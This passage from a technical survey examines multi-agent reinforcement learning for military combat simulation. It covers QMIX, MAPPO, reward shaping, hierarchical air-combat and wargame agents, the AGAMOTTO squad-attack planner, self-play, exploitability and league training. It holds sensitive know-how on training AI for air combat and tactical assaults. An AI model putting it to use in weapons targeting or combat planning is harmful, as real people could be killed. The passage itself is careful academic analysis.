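Q_tot = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ; s), with ∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every unit i

The second part is the monotonic mixing rule, under which raising one unit's value can never lower the team's value. The team's value is therefore highest when each unit picks its own highest-valued action. The designers enforce the rule by keeping the mixing network's weights non-negative. Other networks set those weights from the full state, so the same Qᵢ can affect the team's value more in some situations than in others. After training, engineers can discard the mixing network and keep only the units' own networks.

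### Two units that learn to hold

The mixing rule has a drawback when one unit's best action depends on what another does at the same moment. Suppose two units do best by advancing together, which scores 8, while both holding scores 0 and one advancing alone loses 12.

Assume each unit has five actions, one that advances and four that hold in different ways, such as facing in different directions. An untrained unit that picks at random advances 20% of the time. If p is the probability that the partner advances, an independent learner can expect the following scores:

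- Advance: 8p − 12(1 − p) = 20p − 12
- Hold: −12p + 0(1 − p) = −12p

At p = 0.2, advancing averages −8 and holding averages −2.4, so the unit and its partner both learn to hold more often. Once p falls to 0.1, the averages are −10 and −1.2, so holding has an even larger advantage. Eventually both units hold almost all the time.

Exploration rarely helps them. If each unit picks a random action on 5% of steps and advances on 1% of all steps, one unit advances alone on about 2% of steps, but both advance together on only one step in 10,000.

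The starting point decides the result here. Advancing has a better average than holding whenever p is above 3/8. With only one way to hold, random units would start at p = 0.5, where advancing averages −2 and holding −6, so they would learn to advance. A designer could therefore change the team's tactics just by adding more ways to hold.

QMIX can fail on the same data. A unit is better off advancing if its partner advances, but holding if its partner holds. QMIX's monotonic mixing rule cannot represent this reversal, so it has to rank either advancing or holding first in both cases. The table shows the closest fit of each kind when both units advance 20% of the time.

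| Outcome | Share of the data | True score | Closest fit with advancing first | Closest fit with holding first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both advance | 4% | 8 | 8 | −9.8 |
| One advances alone | 32% | −12 | −4 | −9.8 |
| Both hold | 64% | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Average squared error | | | 30.7 | 14.2 |

Training reduces the error, so it favours the last column, where the best plan has a value of −9.8 although its true score is 8. The team therefore holds, even though its training in the simulator included many successful joint advances.

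*Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) uses the same scores but gives each unit two ways to hold. It concludes that even if every joint action counted equally, QMIX would value the joint advance at −12 and the units would hold. That fit has a total squared error of 400 over the nine joint actions, but valuing the joint advance at 8 and every other joint action at −6 reduces the error to 288. The failure therefore depends on how often the units try each combination as well as on the mixing rule. The paper's remedy, which gives more weight to joint actions that the mixing network undervalues, makes sense either way.

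Researchers call this pattern relative overgeneralisation. A unit judges an action by its average result with an unreliable partner, and so rejects one that works very well with the right partner. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) reports the pattern in several leading algorithms and proposes a method in which each unit assumes during training that its teammates will respond in the best possible way. With the scores above, advancing would then be worth 8 and holding 0, so both units would advance. The basic version of the method has to compare joint actions, which takes much more computation in large teams.

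Holding is a mistake under these scores, though it may look like sensible caution. If a team has learned to advance but one partner fails to move with probability q, the team would average 8 − 20q, which is better than holding as long as q is below 40%. With a larger penalty or a less reliable partner, the optimistic method could be the dangerous one. The problem persists in recent work. *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) describes a test in which a set number of agents had to choose the same action, and every standard method succeeded much less often once the researchers added a penalty for miscoordination.

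### Multi-agent PPO

Actor-critic methods train two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return from the current state. An action's advantage, A, is how much better it turned out than the critic expected. In the simplest version,

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V is the critic's estimate. If the critic expected 5, and the unit received 1 and reached a state worth 6, then with γ = 0.9 the advantage is 1 + 5.4 − 5 = 1.4, and training makes the action more likely.

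*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) applied this approach to teams using Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that trained the agents in the UK coastal scenario. In multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), the critic receives information about the whole state, while each actor receives only its own unit's observations. In independent PPO (IPPO), the critic also receives only local observations. Only the actors run after training, so units in both versions can act without communicating.

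The actor's training maximises this quantity, averaged over the units and steps in a batch:

L = min(cA, clip(c, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) + σS

- c is the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's. If the probability rises from 10% to 15%, c is 1.5.
- A is the advantage. A positive value favours making the action more likely, and a negative one favours making it less likely.
- clip(c, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) limits c to a narrow range. If ε is 0.1, the range is 0.9 to 1.1.
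- min takes the smaller of the two products, which removes any benefit from moving too far in the favoured direction.
- S is the entropy, which measures how random the policy is, and σ sets its weight. This term stops the unit from settling on one action too early.

If c = 1.5, ε = 0.1 and A = 2, the unclipped product is 3 and the clipped one is 2.2. The formula uses the smaller value, 2.2, so raising the probability above 11% doesn't increase the result. If A is −2 instead, the products are −3 and −2.2. The formula uses −3, so training can still reverse an increase that turned out to be a mistake.

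This restraint is useful in a team because each unit's update changes the environment for its teammates. In StarCraft battles, Yu and colleagues found that ε values of 0.2 and above often gave worse results, while 0.05 made learning slower but steadier. Reusing the same data too many times also hurt performance on difficult tasks. They suspect that smaller policy changes reduce the moving-target problem, but did not test this directly.

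MAPPO does not solve credit assignment. When units share a reward and the critic uses only the shared state, every unit receives the same advantage at a given step, whether it fired the decisive shot or flew the wrong way. The two units above can also still learn to hold, because the clipped objective limits the size of each update but does not change its direction.

### Reward shaping

A reward only for winning matches the goal, but an untrained team may almost never win. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. The StarCraft benchmark that Rashid and colleagues introduced has a sparse reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and a default reward that also counts damage and kills.

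The extra rewards can change what the team learns. Under the attack reward in the three-against-three dogfights, an aircraft that held a perfect position forever without firing would collect 0.05 points per step, or 0.05 / (1 − 0.995) = 10 points in total after discounting. The best possible kill, made immediately, is also worth 10 points, so the aircraft would have little incentive to hurry. The trained teams did shoot, but a slightly larger position reward might have taught them to follow the enemy instead.

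Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) penalised both teams for a draw in *StarCraft+* to discourage them from avoiding combat. This is reasonable in a benchmark, but a real unit sometimes ought to break contact, and such a penalty would discourage it from doing so.

A safer form of shaping uses a progress score Φ and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from state s to state s′. A unit gains points when it moves closer to the objective and loses them when it moves away. If Φ is zero at the end of the battle, the discounted additions sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. No policy can change s₀, so the ranking of policies stays the same. With several learners, though, the additions may still influence which of several stable outcomes the team reaches.

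Another option is to reward units for reaching unfamiliar states, as with the "curiosity" reward in the coastal scenario. Lee and colleagues tried this in a TABX task where units lost points while they were near the enemy until they landed a hit. With this reward, MAPPO began to win at a meaningful rate after 15 million steps.

### One network for identical units

Designers often train one network for all units of the same type, which is called parameter sharing. Three identical aircraft then provide three times as much experience for the same set of weights. Gross and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a shared network needs less data to learn, while separate networks can specialise but usually need more training.

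Two units with the same network and observation have the same action probabilities, so they may both go left when one should go right. Adding an identity number to the observation lets them learn different roles. A mixed force, such as the F-16s and A-4s, needs either separate networks or an input that identifies the aircraft type.

Units that share a network all have the same flaws. Suppose a policy makes a fatal error in 1% of situations. If two units erred independently, both would fail 0.01% of the time. With a shared network and similar observations, that figure could be close to 1%, so a second unit would be a poor backup for the first. An opponent who discovered a flaw could use it against the whole team.

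### Which methods do well

PPO has done well in many battles in recent benchmarks, but the results do not show that any one method is best. In 2026, Lee and colleagues compared MAPPO, IPPO, QMIX and independent Q-learning in eight TABX scenarios, with five training runs of each. The two PPO methods did well in most scenarios, and QMIX did better than independent Q-learning in several. When the trained teams fought each other, MAPPO had the best average.

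IPPO beat MAPPO in three of the eight scenarios, even though MAPPO's central critic had more information. That critic's estimates were much better when enemies began out of sight, but little or no better when each unit could observe what mattered. Extra information can also make a critic's estimates worse if most of it is irrelevant. A military project has good reason to try the simpler independent version before assuming that central training is worth the extra effort.

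Li and colleagues tested eight algorithms in StarCraft battles, with both teams learning at once. They did not include PPO, so their results cannot be combined with Lee's into a single ranking. DOP, an actor-critic method, led in four of the seven scenarios for most of training, and QMIX led in two. DOP's advantage was largest in the harder battles, while the value-based methods improved more steadily.

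High scores on older benchmarks are weaker evidence. Many algorithms win nearly 100% of battles against the built-in opponent in the original StarCraft benchmark. But Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which QMIX and MAPPO did about as well when each unit's only inputs were its identity number and the time step. The teams could not see the enemy, so they must have won largely by memorising a sequence of moves that worked against a predictable opponent.

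## Dividing decisions between commanders and units

With the methods described so far, each unit has a single policy that makes all its decisions, from small steering corrections to whether to continue an attack. This approach, known as flat learning, can work well in short fights between small teams, but it gets much harder as operations get longer and involve more units. A hierarchical policy splits the decisions much as an army does, with a higher level deciding what a unit should do for a while and a lower level deciding how to do it.

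### Why flat learning fails in long operations

In the three-against-three dogfights, a reward 1,000 steps (ten seconds) away is discounted to almost nothing. A flat policy therefore has almost no incentive to begin a manoeuvre that brings a reward only after half a minute. A higher discount factor would fix this but make credit assignment harder, because thousands of earlier actions could then have contributed to each reward.

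A flat learner also has to discover useful plans one small action at a time. Suppose each unit on a hexagonal board can move to one of six neighbouring spaces or stay put. The chance that an untrained unit makes five particular moves in a row is 1 in 16,807. If three units have to arrive together, the chance that each makes its own five moves is about 1 in 4.7 trillion. More than one route usually works, but untrained units still very rarely find a coordinated plan by chance.

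Atlatl, a simple turn-based wargame from the US Naval Postgraduate School, uses such a board. *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* (Black and Darken, 2024) uses Atlatl because researchers can test learning methods on it quickly. Each side scores points for holding cities and damaging enemy units, and destroying a full-strength unit is worth 100 points.

In his dissertation, Black trained flat agents on boards of increasing size, with more units on the larger ones. Each agent trained for 10 million steps and then played 100,000 games against a script that attacks when its side is stronger and defends when it is weaker. Some agents received data on the whole board, while others had a local view that shows the area around the moving unit in detail and compresses everything further away.

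| Board | Learned, local view | Learned, whole board | Script | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 181 | 32 | 50 | −340 |
| 5 × 5 | 225 | −489 | 124 | −629 |
| 6 × 6 | 88 | −654 | 125 | −724 |
| 8 × 8 | −395 | −886 | 131 | −948 |
| 10 × 10 | −620 | −1,116 | 135 | −1,158 |
| 12 × 12 | −909 | −1,307 | 129 | −1,365 |

The raw scores exaggerate the decline, because a side with more units has more to lose, and even random play scores worse on larger boards. A fairer measure is how much of the distance from the random score to the script's score an agent covers. The local-view agent covers 96% of it on the 6 × 6 board but only 31% on the 12 × 12 board, where the whole-board agent covers 4%. The decline is therefore real, but it only shows that 10 million steps were too few for the larger boards, and more training might have narrowed the gap.

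### Options

An option is a course of action that lasts for several steps. Selmonaj and colleagues define an option c by three parts:

c = (I_c, π_c, β_c)

- I_c is the start condition, the set of states in which the higher level may choose the option.
- π_c is the inner policy, which picks the individual actions while the option runs.
- β_c is the stopping condition, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state.

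In the dogfights, "attack" is an option whose inner policy flies the aircraft and fires the cannon. It runs for 15 low-level steps at most, or until an aircraft is destroyed, and then the commander chooses again. Because options can vary in length, the formal model is a semi-Markov game, in which the transition function gives the probability of both the next state and the time taken to reach it. The commander's reward for an option is the total reward accumulated while it runs.

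The commander therefore has a much shorter problem to solve. A reward 1,000 simulation steps away may be only 67 commander decisions away. If the algorithm discounts once per decision, that reward keeps 71% of its value, compared with 0.7% for a flat policy. If it discounts by elapsed time instead, this advantage disappears, but the commander still has far fewer decisions to learn.

However, a hierarchy can rule out good plans. Black and Darken note that the best solution within a hierarchy is not necessarily the best solution to the original problem. For instance, a commander that must send all three units in a group to the same place will never find a plan that sends two left and one right.

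### The Swiss air-combat system

The dogfight system comes from IDSIA, an AI research institute in Lugano, and armasuisse, Switzerland's defence procurement office. It has three low-level policies for each aircraft type. All three receive the same penalties for losing the aircraft and for shooting, but each is rewarded for different things.

- Attack earns points mainly for kills.
- Engage earns up to 0.05 points per step for flying level behind the enemy, within cannon range and pointing at it. The reward multiplies these factors, so one poor factor spoils the rest. An aircraft that is otherwise perfectly placed gets 61% of the maximum if it is 10 degrees off the enemy's tail, and 14% if it is 20 degrees off. Kills earn nothing.
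- Defend earns points for increasing the distance to the enemy and loses them for reducing it. Before discounting, an aircraft that flees and comes back gains nothing overall.

The F-16s share one commander network and the A-4s share another. Each aircraft runs its network separately on its own partial view of the fight, so no agent oversees the whole battle or gives orders to the others. The commander gains 1 to 5 points for a kill and loses 5 when its aircraft crashes or an opponent destroys it. This reward doesn't favour any particular option, so the commander has to learn when each one is useful.

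An earlier two-dimensional system gave its commander more guidance through the reward. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) added 0.1 points for attacking an enemy from a favourable position, and the same for escaping when the enemy had the advantage. Some of the commander's good decisions therefore reflected tactics that its designers had built into the reward.

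Training in the newer system proceeds in stages, starting with one aircraft against another. The opponent first flies towards random points, then chases the learner and fires. Next, each policy fights itself. In the last stage, a form of league training, it faces a random mixture of the policies from the stage before. The F-16's final attack policy won 64% of its fights against its previous version and lost 15%, while the A-4's won 56% and lost 19%.

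Selmonaj and colleagues then froze the low-level policies and trained the commanders in three-against-three fights. Freezing the policies keeps the meaning of "attack" fixed while the commanders train, which removes one source of the moving-target problem. The first stage took about 10 hours on a 32-core processor, and each later stage and each commander took up to 30 hours. If those times apply to each policy separately, the whole system needs up to 660 hours of training. But designers who only want different tactics can retrain the commanders alone.

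The team also began connecting its simulator to VR-Forces, a widely used military simulation program, so that the trained aircraft could appear in larger scenarios and eventually fly against human pilots. That integration was still unfinished in October 2025. All the reported fights took place in the team's own simulator, which is much faster than VR-Forces.

### What 1,000 fights show

The researchers tested each combination of algorithm and team size in 1,000 fights. Their new algorithm, MASPO, penalises large policy changes, whereas MAPPO clips them.

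| Fight | Policy | Win | Draw | Loss | Attack | Engage | Defend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 vs 3 | MASPO commander | 90% | 3% | 7% | 76% | 20% | 4% |
| 3 vs 3 | MAPPO commander | 88% | 3% | 9% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| 3 vs 3 | Flat | 0% | 2% | 98% | – | – | – |
| 5 vs 5 | MASPO commander | 87% | 4% | 9% | 77% | 18% | 5% |
| 5 vs 5 | MAPPO commander | 82% | 6% | 12% | 59% | 36% | 5% |
| 5 vs 5 | Flat | 0% | 5% | 95% | – | – | – |
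| 10 vs 10 | MASPO commander | 83% | 6% | 11% | 72% | 21% | 7% |
| 10 vs 10 | MAPPO commander | 80% | 7% | 13% | 61% | 33% | 6% |
| 10 vs 10 | Flat | 0% | 6% | 94% | – | – | – |

The flat team's 0% result is weak evidence that hierarchy itself helps. Its policy had no staged training, so it had to learn to fly, manoeuvre and shoot while fighting opponents that had already completed every training stage. Selmonaj and colleagues did not test hierarchy and staged training separately, so a flat policy with the same preparation might have done much better.

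The contest between blue and red is more informative about the commander. Both teams had the same low-level policies, but red chose among them at random, with probabilities of 70% for attack, 20% for engage and 10% for defend. Blue's MASPO commanders chose attack 76% of the time, engage 20% and defend 4%. Since the two sides could fly equally well and used the policies in similar proportions, most of blue's advantage probably came from choosing the right policy at the right moment.

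Random choice is easy to beat, though, because a red aircraft might start to flee just as an enemy crosses its sights. The 90% win rate therefore does not show how blue would do against an enemy that also chose well. Blue also faced only flying styles from the fixed set of policies, which its own aircraft had practised against.

The results for larger teams are encouraging because the commanders had trained only in three-against-three fights. Each commander observes a fixed number of nearby aircraft, so the networks can run unchanged in a fight of any size. But the test fights could last ten times as long as those in training, since most large battles would otherwise have ended in draws. The win rate therefore measures whether blue eventually destroys every opponent, which could take longer than a real aircraft's fuel would allow.

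An earlier version did not scale as well. Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2023) found in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat Maneuvering* that the commander helped small teams, but that larger fights tended towards draws and equal numbers of wins and losses. They attributed this partly to the commander's limited view, which covered three opponents and two teammates. The newer commander does better with an even narrower view of two opponents and one teammate, so a limited view can't be the whole explanation. The cause can't be identified because too much else changed between the two systems, including the flight model, the options and possibly the time available.

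### Reading a team's style

The two teams differed clearly in how often they chose the attack option in three-against-three fights, but the gap narrowed as the fights grew. MASPO's rate fell from 76% to 72%, while MAPPO's rose from 56% to 61%. Selmonaj and colleagues describe MASPO as becoming more cautious in larger battles, which fits the trend, but it still attacked more often than MAPPO at every size.

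Pilots who practised only against the MASPO team might therefore be less prepared for opponents that wait for a better position. But the frequencies are averages that combine both aircraft types, so a 76% share of attack could mean that both types behave alike or that the F-16s attack almost constantly while the A-4s hold back. They also omit timing, so two teams with identical proportions could use defend in different situations. Selmonaj and colleagues do not report how much the frequencies vary between training runs, so the difference in style may come from the algorithms or from chance in training.

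### Choosing among behaviours in Atlatl

Black tried another way of choosing between behaviours, which he calls a multi-model. It contains several complete behaviours, some scripted and some learned. Each has its own neural network, which predicts the final score the side would get by using that behaviour for the rest of the game. Whenever a unit has to act, the program selects the behaviour with the highest predicted score, so each choice lasts for a single action.

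On 5 × 5 boards, a multi-model with eight behaviours averaged 130.5 points, compared with 80.3 for the best single behaviour, a script. Adding behaviours generally helped, even poor ones. The average was 82.8 with three scripts, 93.8 with four, and 125.5 with four scripts and two learned behaviours. Adding two weak learned specialists raised it to 130.5, but that gain was not statistically significant. Scripts accounted for about three quarters of the choices.

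A behaviour that is poor overall may be excellent in a few positions, which would explain why weak additions do no harm. But the predictions were off by 65 to 80 points on average, so the program may sometimes pick a behaviour because its prediction is too high. Black acknowledges that he could not yet distinguish between the two explanations. The predictions are also based on the scripted opponent used in the tests, and could be wrong against any other.

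### A learned manager with scripted units

The hybrid system in Black and Darken's *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (December 2025) uses learning only at the higher level. Each learned manager directs three scripted units on a 10 × 10 board. It picks one of 49 overlapping areas, and the units move there, attacking any enemy that comes within range. Once inside, they follow their usual script, using only information about that area. The manager chooses again when all its surviving units have arrived.

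This makes the manager's task much smaller, because it makes far fewer decisions and does not need to learn how to move or shoot. The stopping condition is a weakness, though. Arrival is the only trigger Black and Darken describe, so one blocked unit could keep the other two waiting for new orders.

The study compared five managers, each trained on a different set of ten scenarios, with the script alone and with learned agents that moved every unit individually.

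| Training run | Script alone | Learned units | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20 | −572 | 692 |
| 2 | −64 | −366 | 671 |
| 3 | 162 | −334 | 580 |
| 4 | −117 | −693 | 13 |
| 5 | 263 | −1,051 | 493 |
| Average | 45 | −603 | 490 |

Black and Darken give −0.9 as the script's overall average, but their five results average 45. The hybrid's lead is large with either average. Holding one city earns 24 points per phase, so 490 points equals holding it for about half of a 40-phase game.

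The hybrid beat the script in every run, but its score varied from 13 to 692. Each score comes from 100,000 games, and the reported standard errors of about 3 points do not cover the much larger differences between training runs and sets of scenarios. All agents trained for 10 million steps, but if a step is one decision, a manager's step covers several moves by three units. The managers would then have experienced far more play, putting the learned units at a disadvantage.

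A larger problem is that Black and Darken tested each manager with the random seed that had generated its training scenarios, and apparently on the same ten scenarios. In his dissertation, Black reports that a manager trained on an unlimited supply of random scenarios did not beat the script. The hybrid's lead may therefore depend on training on known scenarios. That would be enough for an exercise with fixed scenarios, but a planner facing a new situation could not rely on that lead.

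### When more levels make things worse

In Black's most ambitious system, commanders directed managers, who directed units, and a multi-model made the choices at all three levels. He tested it on 20 × 20 boards with 9 to 27 units per side, then replaced some of the multi-models with scripts.

| Commander | Manager | Units | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Script | 94 |
| Script | Script | Script | −152 |
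| Script | Multi-model | Script | −278 |
| Script | Multi-model | Multi-model | −916 |
| Multi-model | Multi-model | Multi-model | −949 |

Putting scripted commanders and managers above the scripted units lowered the score by 246 points, so part of the problem was the hierarchy itself. A commander could choose only once every 40 phases in an 80-phase game, and a manager had nine areas to choose from, compared with 49 in the hybrid. The largest loss, 638 points, came from replacing the scripted units with multi-models.

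Black suggests that errors compound between levels. A poor choice by the commander creates a situation that the manager rarely met in training, and the manager's poor choice then puts the units in an unfamiliar situation too. He also tuned each part separately and did not retune them together. The training may have made this worse, because the learned commanders trained with scripted managers and units, and their subordinates in the full system responded differently to the same orders. The Swiss commanders, by contrast, trained with the same low-level policies used in the tests.

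### Learning to propose a squad's attack

AGAMOTTO is a US Army prototype meant to help small-unit leaders test and improve their plans. It has two modes (Corbett, 2026). In simulation mode, which doesn't use learning, the program takes a leader's plan from the Tactical Assault Kit, a widely used planning and mapping system, and runs it in a simulator. The other mode uses reinforcement learning to generate a course of action.

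Corbett tested the learning mode on one task, in which a squad of about ten soldiers had to destroy an enemy squad in a mock village. The simulator supplied the formations and combat rules, so learning had a limited role here too. Training took 2.6 to 3.8 hours on one desktop computer, within the six hours Corbett allows for planning. But none of the five versions reached the ratio of enemy kills to friendly survival that would count as success.

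Corbett thinks the agents settled too early on a locally good solution, and the reward values may explain why. Killing ten enemies and destroying their unit earns 9.5 points, while moving closer to the enemy earns 0.002 points per decision. Over an episode of 5,000 decisions, a squad could earn 10 points by approaching slowly and never fighting. One version averaged 8.2 points with no kills and no losses, so its positive reward must have come from getting closer.

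The agents also observed only their own position and the objective's, which left out most of what a squad leader would consider. Corbett now proposes to use the leader's own plan as the starting point for learning and improve on it, but has not yet tested this. AGAMOTTO is evidence that a plan can be replayed quickly, but its learned part has not yet produced a plan worth following.

### Readable choices and fixed skills

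Named options make a team's behaviour easier to follow, because an instructor can read that an aircraft switched from "engage" to "attack" instead of interpreting a long list of rudder and throttle settings. Three aircraft with three options each have only 27 joint choices at any decision, so testers can check whether the team ever uses a particular combination. In a hybrid, testers can also read the scripts that carry out each choice.

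However, an option is named after the behaviour its designers rewarded, and the aircraft may behave differently. Aircraft using the escape policy in the two-dimensional system could still fire and destroy opponents, although they received no reward for doing so. In the 2023 version, they also became less able to escape as the number of aircraft rose. The newer defend policy receives data on the nearest enemy only, so an aircraft could flee from one opponent into the path of another. The commander has data on both opponents, but it can only select "defend", not a direction. Engineers therefore need to test each low-level policy in the crowded situations where the commander will use it, as well as in the one-against-one fights where it learned.

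The fixed lower-level controllers also limit how the team can adapt, which Selmonaj and colleagues acknowledge may be a handicap in new or fast-changing situations. If the enemy had guided missiles, for example, the commander could only choose among three policies that were not trained to evade them. Adding a missile-evasion policy would mean retraining the commander to use it and then testing both levels again.

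This limit can be useful in a practice opponent, because an instructor may want an enemy with a known set of skills. It is more of a problem in a search for new tactics, which can only find combinations of the skills that the designers provided. If the search never finds a way for one aircraft to shield another, shielding may still be a good tactic that the available skills could not carry out.

On a real aircraft, the switches between policies would need testing too. If each low-level step is one simulation step, the Swiss commander can change its choice every 0.15 seconds. Alternating between two policies could put the aircraft into a dangerous manoeuvre even if each policy is safe on its own.

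## Training against opponents that also learn

Many of the teams described so far, such as Red in the UK coastal scenario and the Swiss commanders, trained against an enemy that never adapted. Such training searches only for the best response to that particular enemy.

If a scripted pilot always breaks left when an attacker closes in, a policy that aims left before the turn scores well against it but loses to a pilot who breaks right. Training also doesn't reward the learner for fixing a weakness that the scripted opponent never exploits. A team can leave its rear unguarded without lowering its score if the scripted enemy never goes there.

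Li and colleagues tested the alternative in *StarCraft+*, where learning algorithms replaced the game's built-in bots. They trained eight algorithms in each of three ways: against the bots, against another algorithm that was learning at the same time, and against a random choice among nine fixed opponents. Teams trained against learning or varied opponents won more often than the bot-trained teams they fought, and used a wider range of actions.

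Teams trained against a learning opponent did slightly better than teams trained against nine fixed ones. Li and colleagues credit the opponent's adaptation, but longer training may also have helped. Their standard training run lasts 10 million steps against a learning opponent and 2 million against the fixed ones.

Learning opponents also made the results less stable, with win rates rising and falling throughout training. When five marines fought six controlled by COMA, the weakest algorithm in even fights, every algorithm nearly always lost. Li and colleagues conclude that current algorithms are very sensitive to small differences in force. However, they note that nine marines cannot beat ten in this game, so firepower may explain most of the losses.

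### Self-play and the circle of tactics

In self-play, the learner fights copies of itself, so its opponent improves along with it and nobody has to script the opponent's behavior. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a two-sided version in which one side's policy stays fixed while the other side adapts to it, and then they swap roles.

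An agent that beats its previous version has not necessarily improved. Suppose two forces each choose a tactic without knowing the other's choice. An ambush destroys a direct attack, an outflanking force gets behind an ambush, and a direct attack catches an outflanking force while it is strung out on the move. The table gives one force's score in this zero-sum game, where the enemy loses whatever that force gains.

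| | Enemy attacks | Enemy outflanks | Enemy ambushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Outflank | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ambush | 2 | −1 | 0 |

If the first policy always attacks, naive self-play goes as follows.

1. The best response to attack is ambush, which gains 2.
2. The best response to ambush is outflank, which gains 1.
3. The best response to outflank is attack, which gains 1, and training is back where it began.

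Each new policy beats the previous one, so a chart of those wins would look like steady improvement even though training is cycling through the same strategies.

Self-play can also overfit a policy to its training partner. In *Territory Paint Wars*, a 2026 study of competitive PPO, a self-play agent's win rate against a randomly moving opponent rose and then collapsed, but its win rate against its training partner showed no sign of this collapse. Having the partner move at random in 20% of episodes prevented the collapse.

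### Nash equilibrium and exploitability

A force can escape the circle by being unpredictable. Suppose it attacks with probability ¼, outflanks with probability ½ and ambushes with probability ¼. The enemy can then expect these scores:

- Attack: ½ × 1 − ¼ × 2 = 0
- Outflank: −¼ × 1 + ¼ × 1 = 0
- Ambush: ¼ × 2 − ½ × 1 = 0

No tactic or mixture of tactics gains anything. Outflanking has the largest share because it deters ambushes, which would otherwise offer the enemy the biggest win.

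If both forces use this mixture, neither can do better by changing its policy alone. This is a Nash equilibrium, which requires that

vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative policy πᵢ′

where vᵢ is player i's expected score and π₋ᵢ stands for the other players' policies. Two forces that each stick to a single tactic cannot be in equilibrium here, because at least one of them could gain by switching.

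Exploitability measures how much the best possible opponent could gain against a policy. In a two-player zero-sum game,

exploitability(π) = v* − min v(π, b)

where the minimum is over all enemy policies b, and v* is the value of the game, the highest average score that a player can guarantee. In the example v* is 0, because both forces have the same options.

A force that always attacks scores −2 against an ambush, so its exploitability is 0 − (−2) = 2. Always outflanking or always ambushing has an exploitability of 1. Choosing each tactic a third of the time reduces exploitability to ⅓, since an enemy that always ambushes would average (2 − 1 + 0) / 3. The ¼–½–¼ mixture has an exploitability of 0.

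Published exploitability figures follow different conventions. If both forces always attack, their exploitabilities add up to 4. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers often call this sum the exploitability. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) divides the sum by the number of players, which gives 2.

### Fictitious self-play and leagues

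Fictitious self-play trains each new policy against an equal mix of all earlier policies. In the example, once the pool holds one attack and one ambush, ambushing scores an average of 1 and outflanking scores an average of 0, so the learner ambushes again. It starts to outflank only when ambushes make up most of the pool. Over many rounds, the shares of the three tactics approach ¼, ½ and ¼.

In two-player zero-sum games, this process provably approaches an equilibrium if the best responses are accurate enough. The guarantee applies to the pool of policies as a whole, so a designer who keeps only the newest policy loses that guarantee and may be left with a single exploitable tactic.

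Selmonaj and colleagues used a small version of this method in their two-dimensional air combat system. In the last stage of training, the fight policy faced a mixture of policies from its four earlier stages. This pool was too small to offer much variety, and the policy from the first stage had only faced stationary targets.

A large pool wastes time on opponents that the learner already beats. Prioritised fictitious self-play therefore picks a frozen opponent B with probability

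f(x_B) / Σ f(x_C), with f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ

where x_B is the learner's win rate against B, the sum covers every opponent C in the pool, and p sets how strongly to favour the hard ones. If the learner beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time and p is 1, it meets them in about 7%, 36% and 57% of its games.

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that even fictitious self-play did not produce strong agents in *StarCraft II*. DeepMind therefore built a league, a population in which some agents train only to expose the weaknesses of others. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes the league's three kinds of agent.

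- Main agents try to beat everyone. They play 35% of their games in self-play and 50% against prioritised past players. The other 15% are mainly against past exploiters and old opponents that they can no longer beat.
- Main exploiters look for flaws in the main agents and play only against them or their earlier versions.
- League exploiters look for weaknesses that the whole league shares.

Exploiters often restart from their initial policy, which encourages them to find new lines of attack. The league had 12 learning agents and created almost 900 players over 44 days. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of rated human players.

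In a smaller experiment, plain self-play reached nearly the same skill rating as a mixture of self-play and prioritised play (1,519 compared with 1,540). But its win rate against its hardest past version averaged only 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture. An agent can therefore have a good overall rating even if it has forgotten a lot about how to beat its past versions. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating to 1,824.

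AlphaStar is encouraging for military simulation, with two reservations. Its agents first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, and DeepMind thought they would have had almost no chance of finding successful strategies without such knowledge. No comparable record exists of a real enemy's decisions in war. The human opponents also did not know whom they were playing, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure how well AlphaStar would hold up against someone who played it repeatedly to find its weaknesses, as a military opponent would have good reason to do.

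Later work has improved league training and reduced the resources it needs. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gives exploiters specific goals, which makes them better at finding weaknesses. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a single drone-racing learner, which races its own past versions 75% of the time and a fixed set of 20 varied opponents the rest of the time.

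Some games may not need a league. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play *Generals.io*, a strategy game in which players cannot see most of the map. The agent trained only against its current self, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The results cover only one-on-one play, and a 74% win rate against one expert does not rule out a strategy that would reliably beat the agent.

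### Policy-Space Response Oracles

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), a loop that calculates the mixture of opponents to train against.

1. Simulate battles between every Blue policy and every Red policy found so far, and record the average scores in a payoff table.
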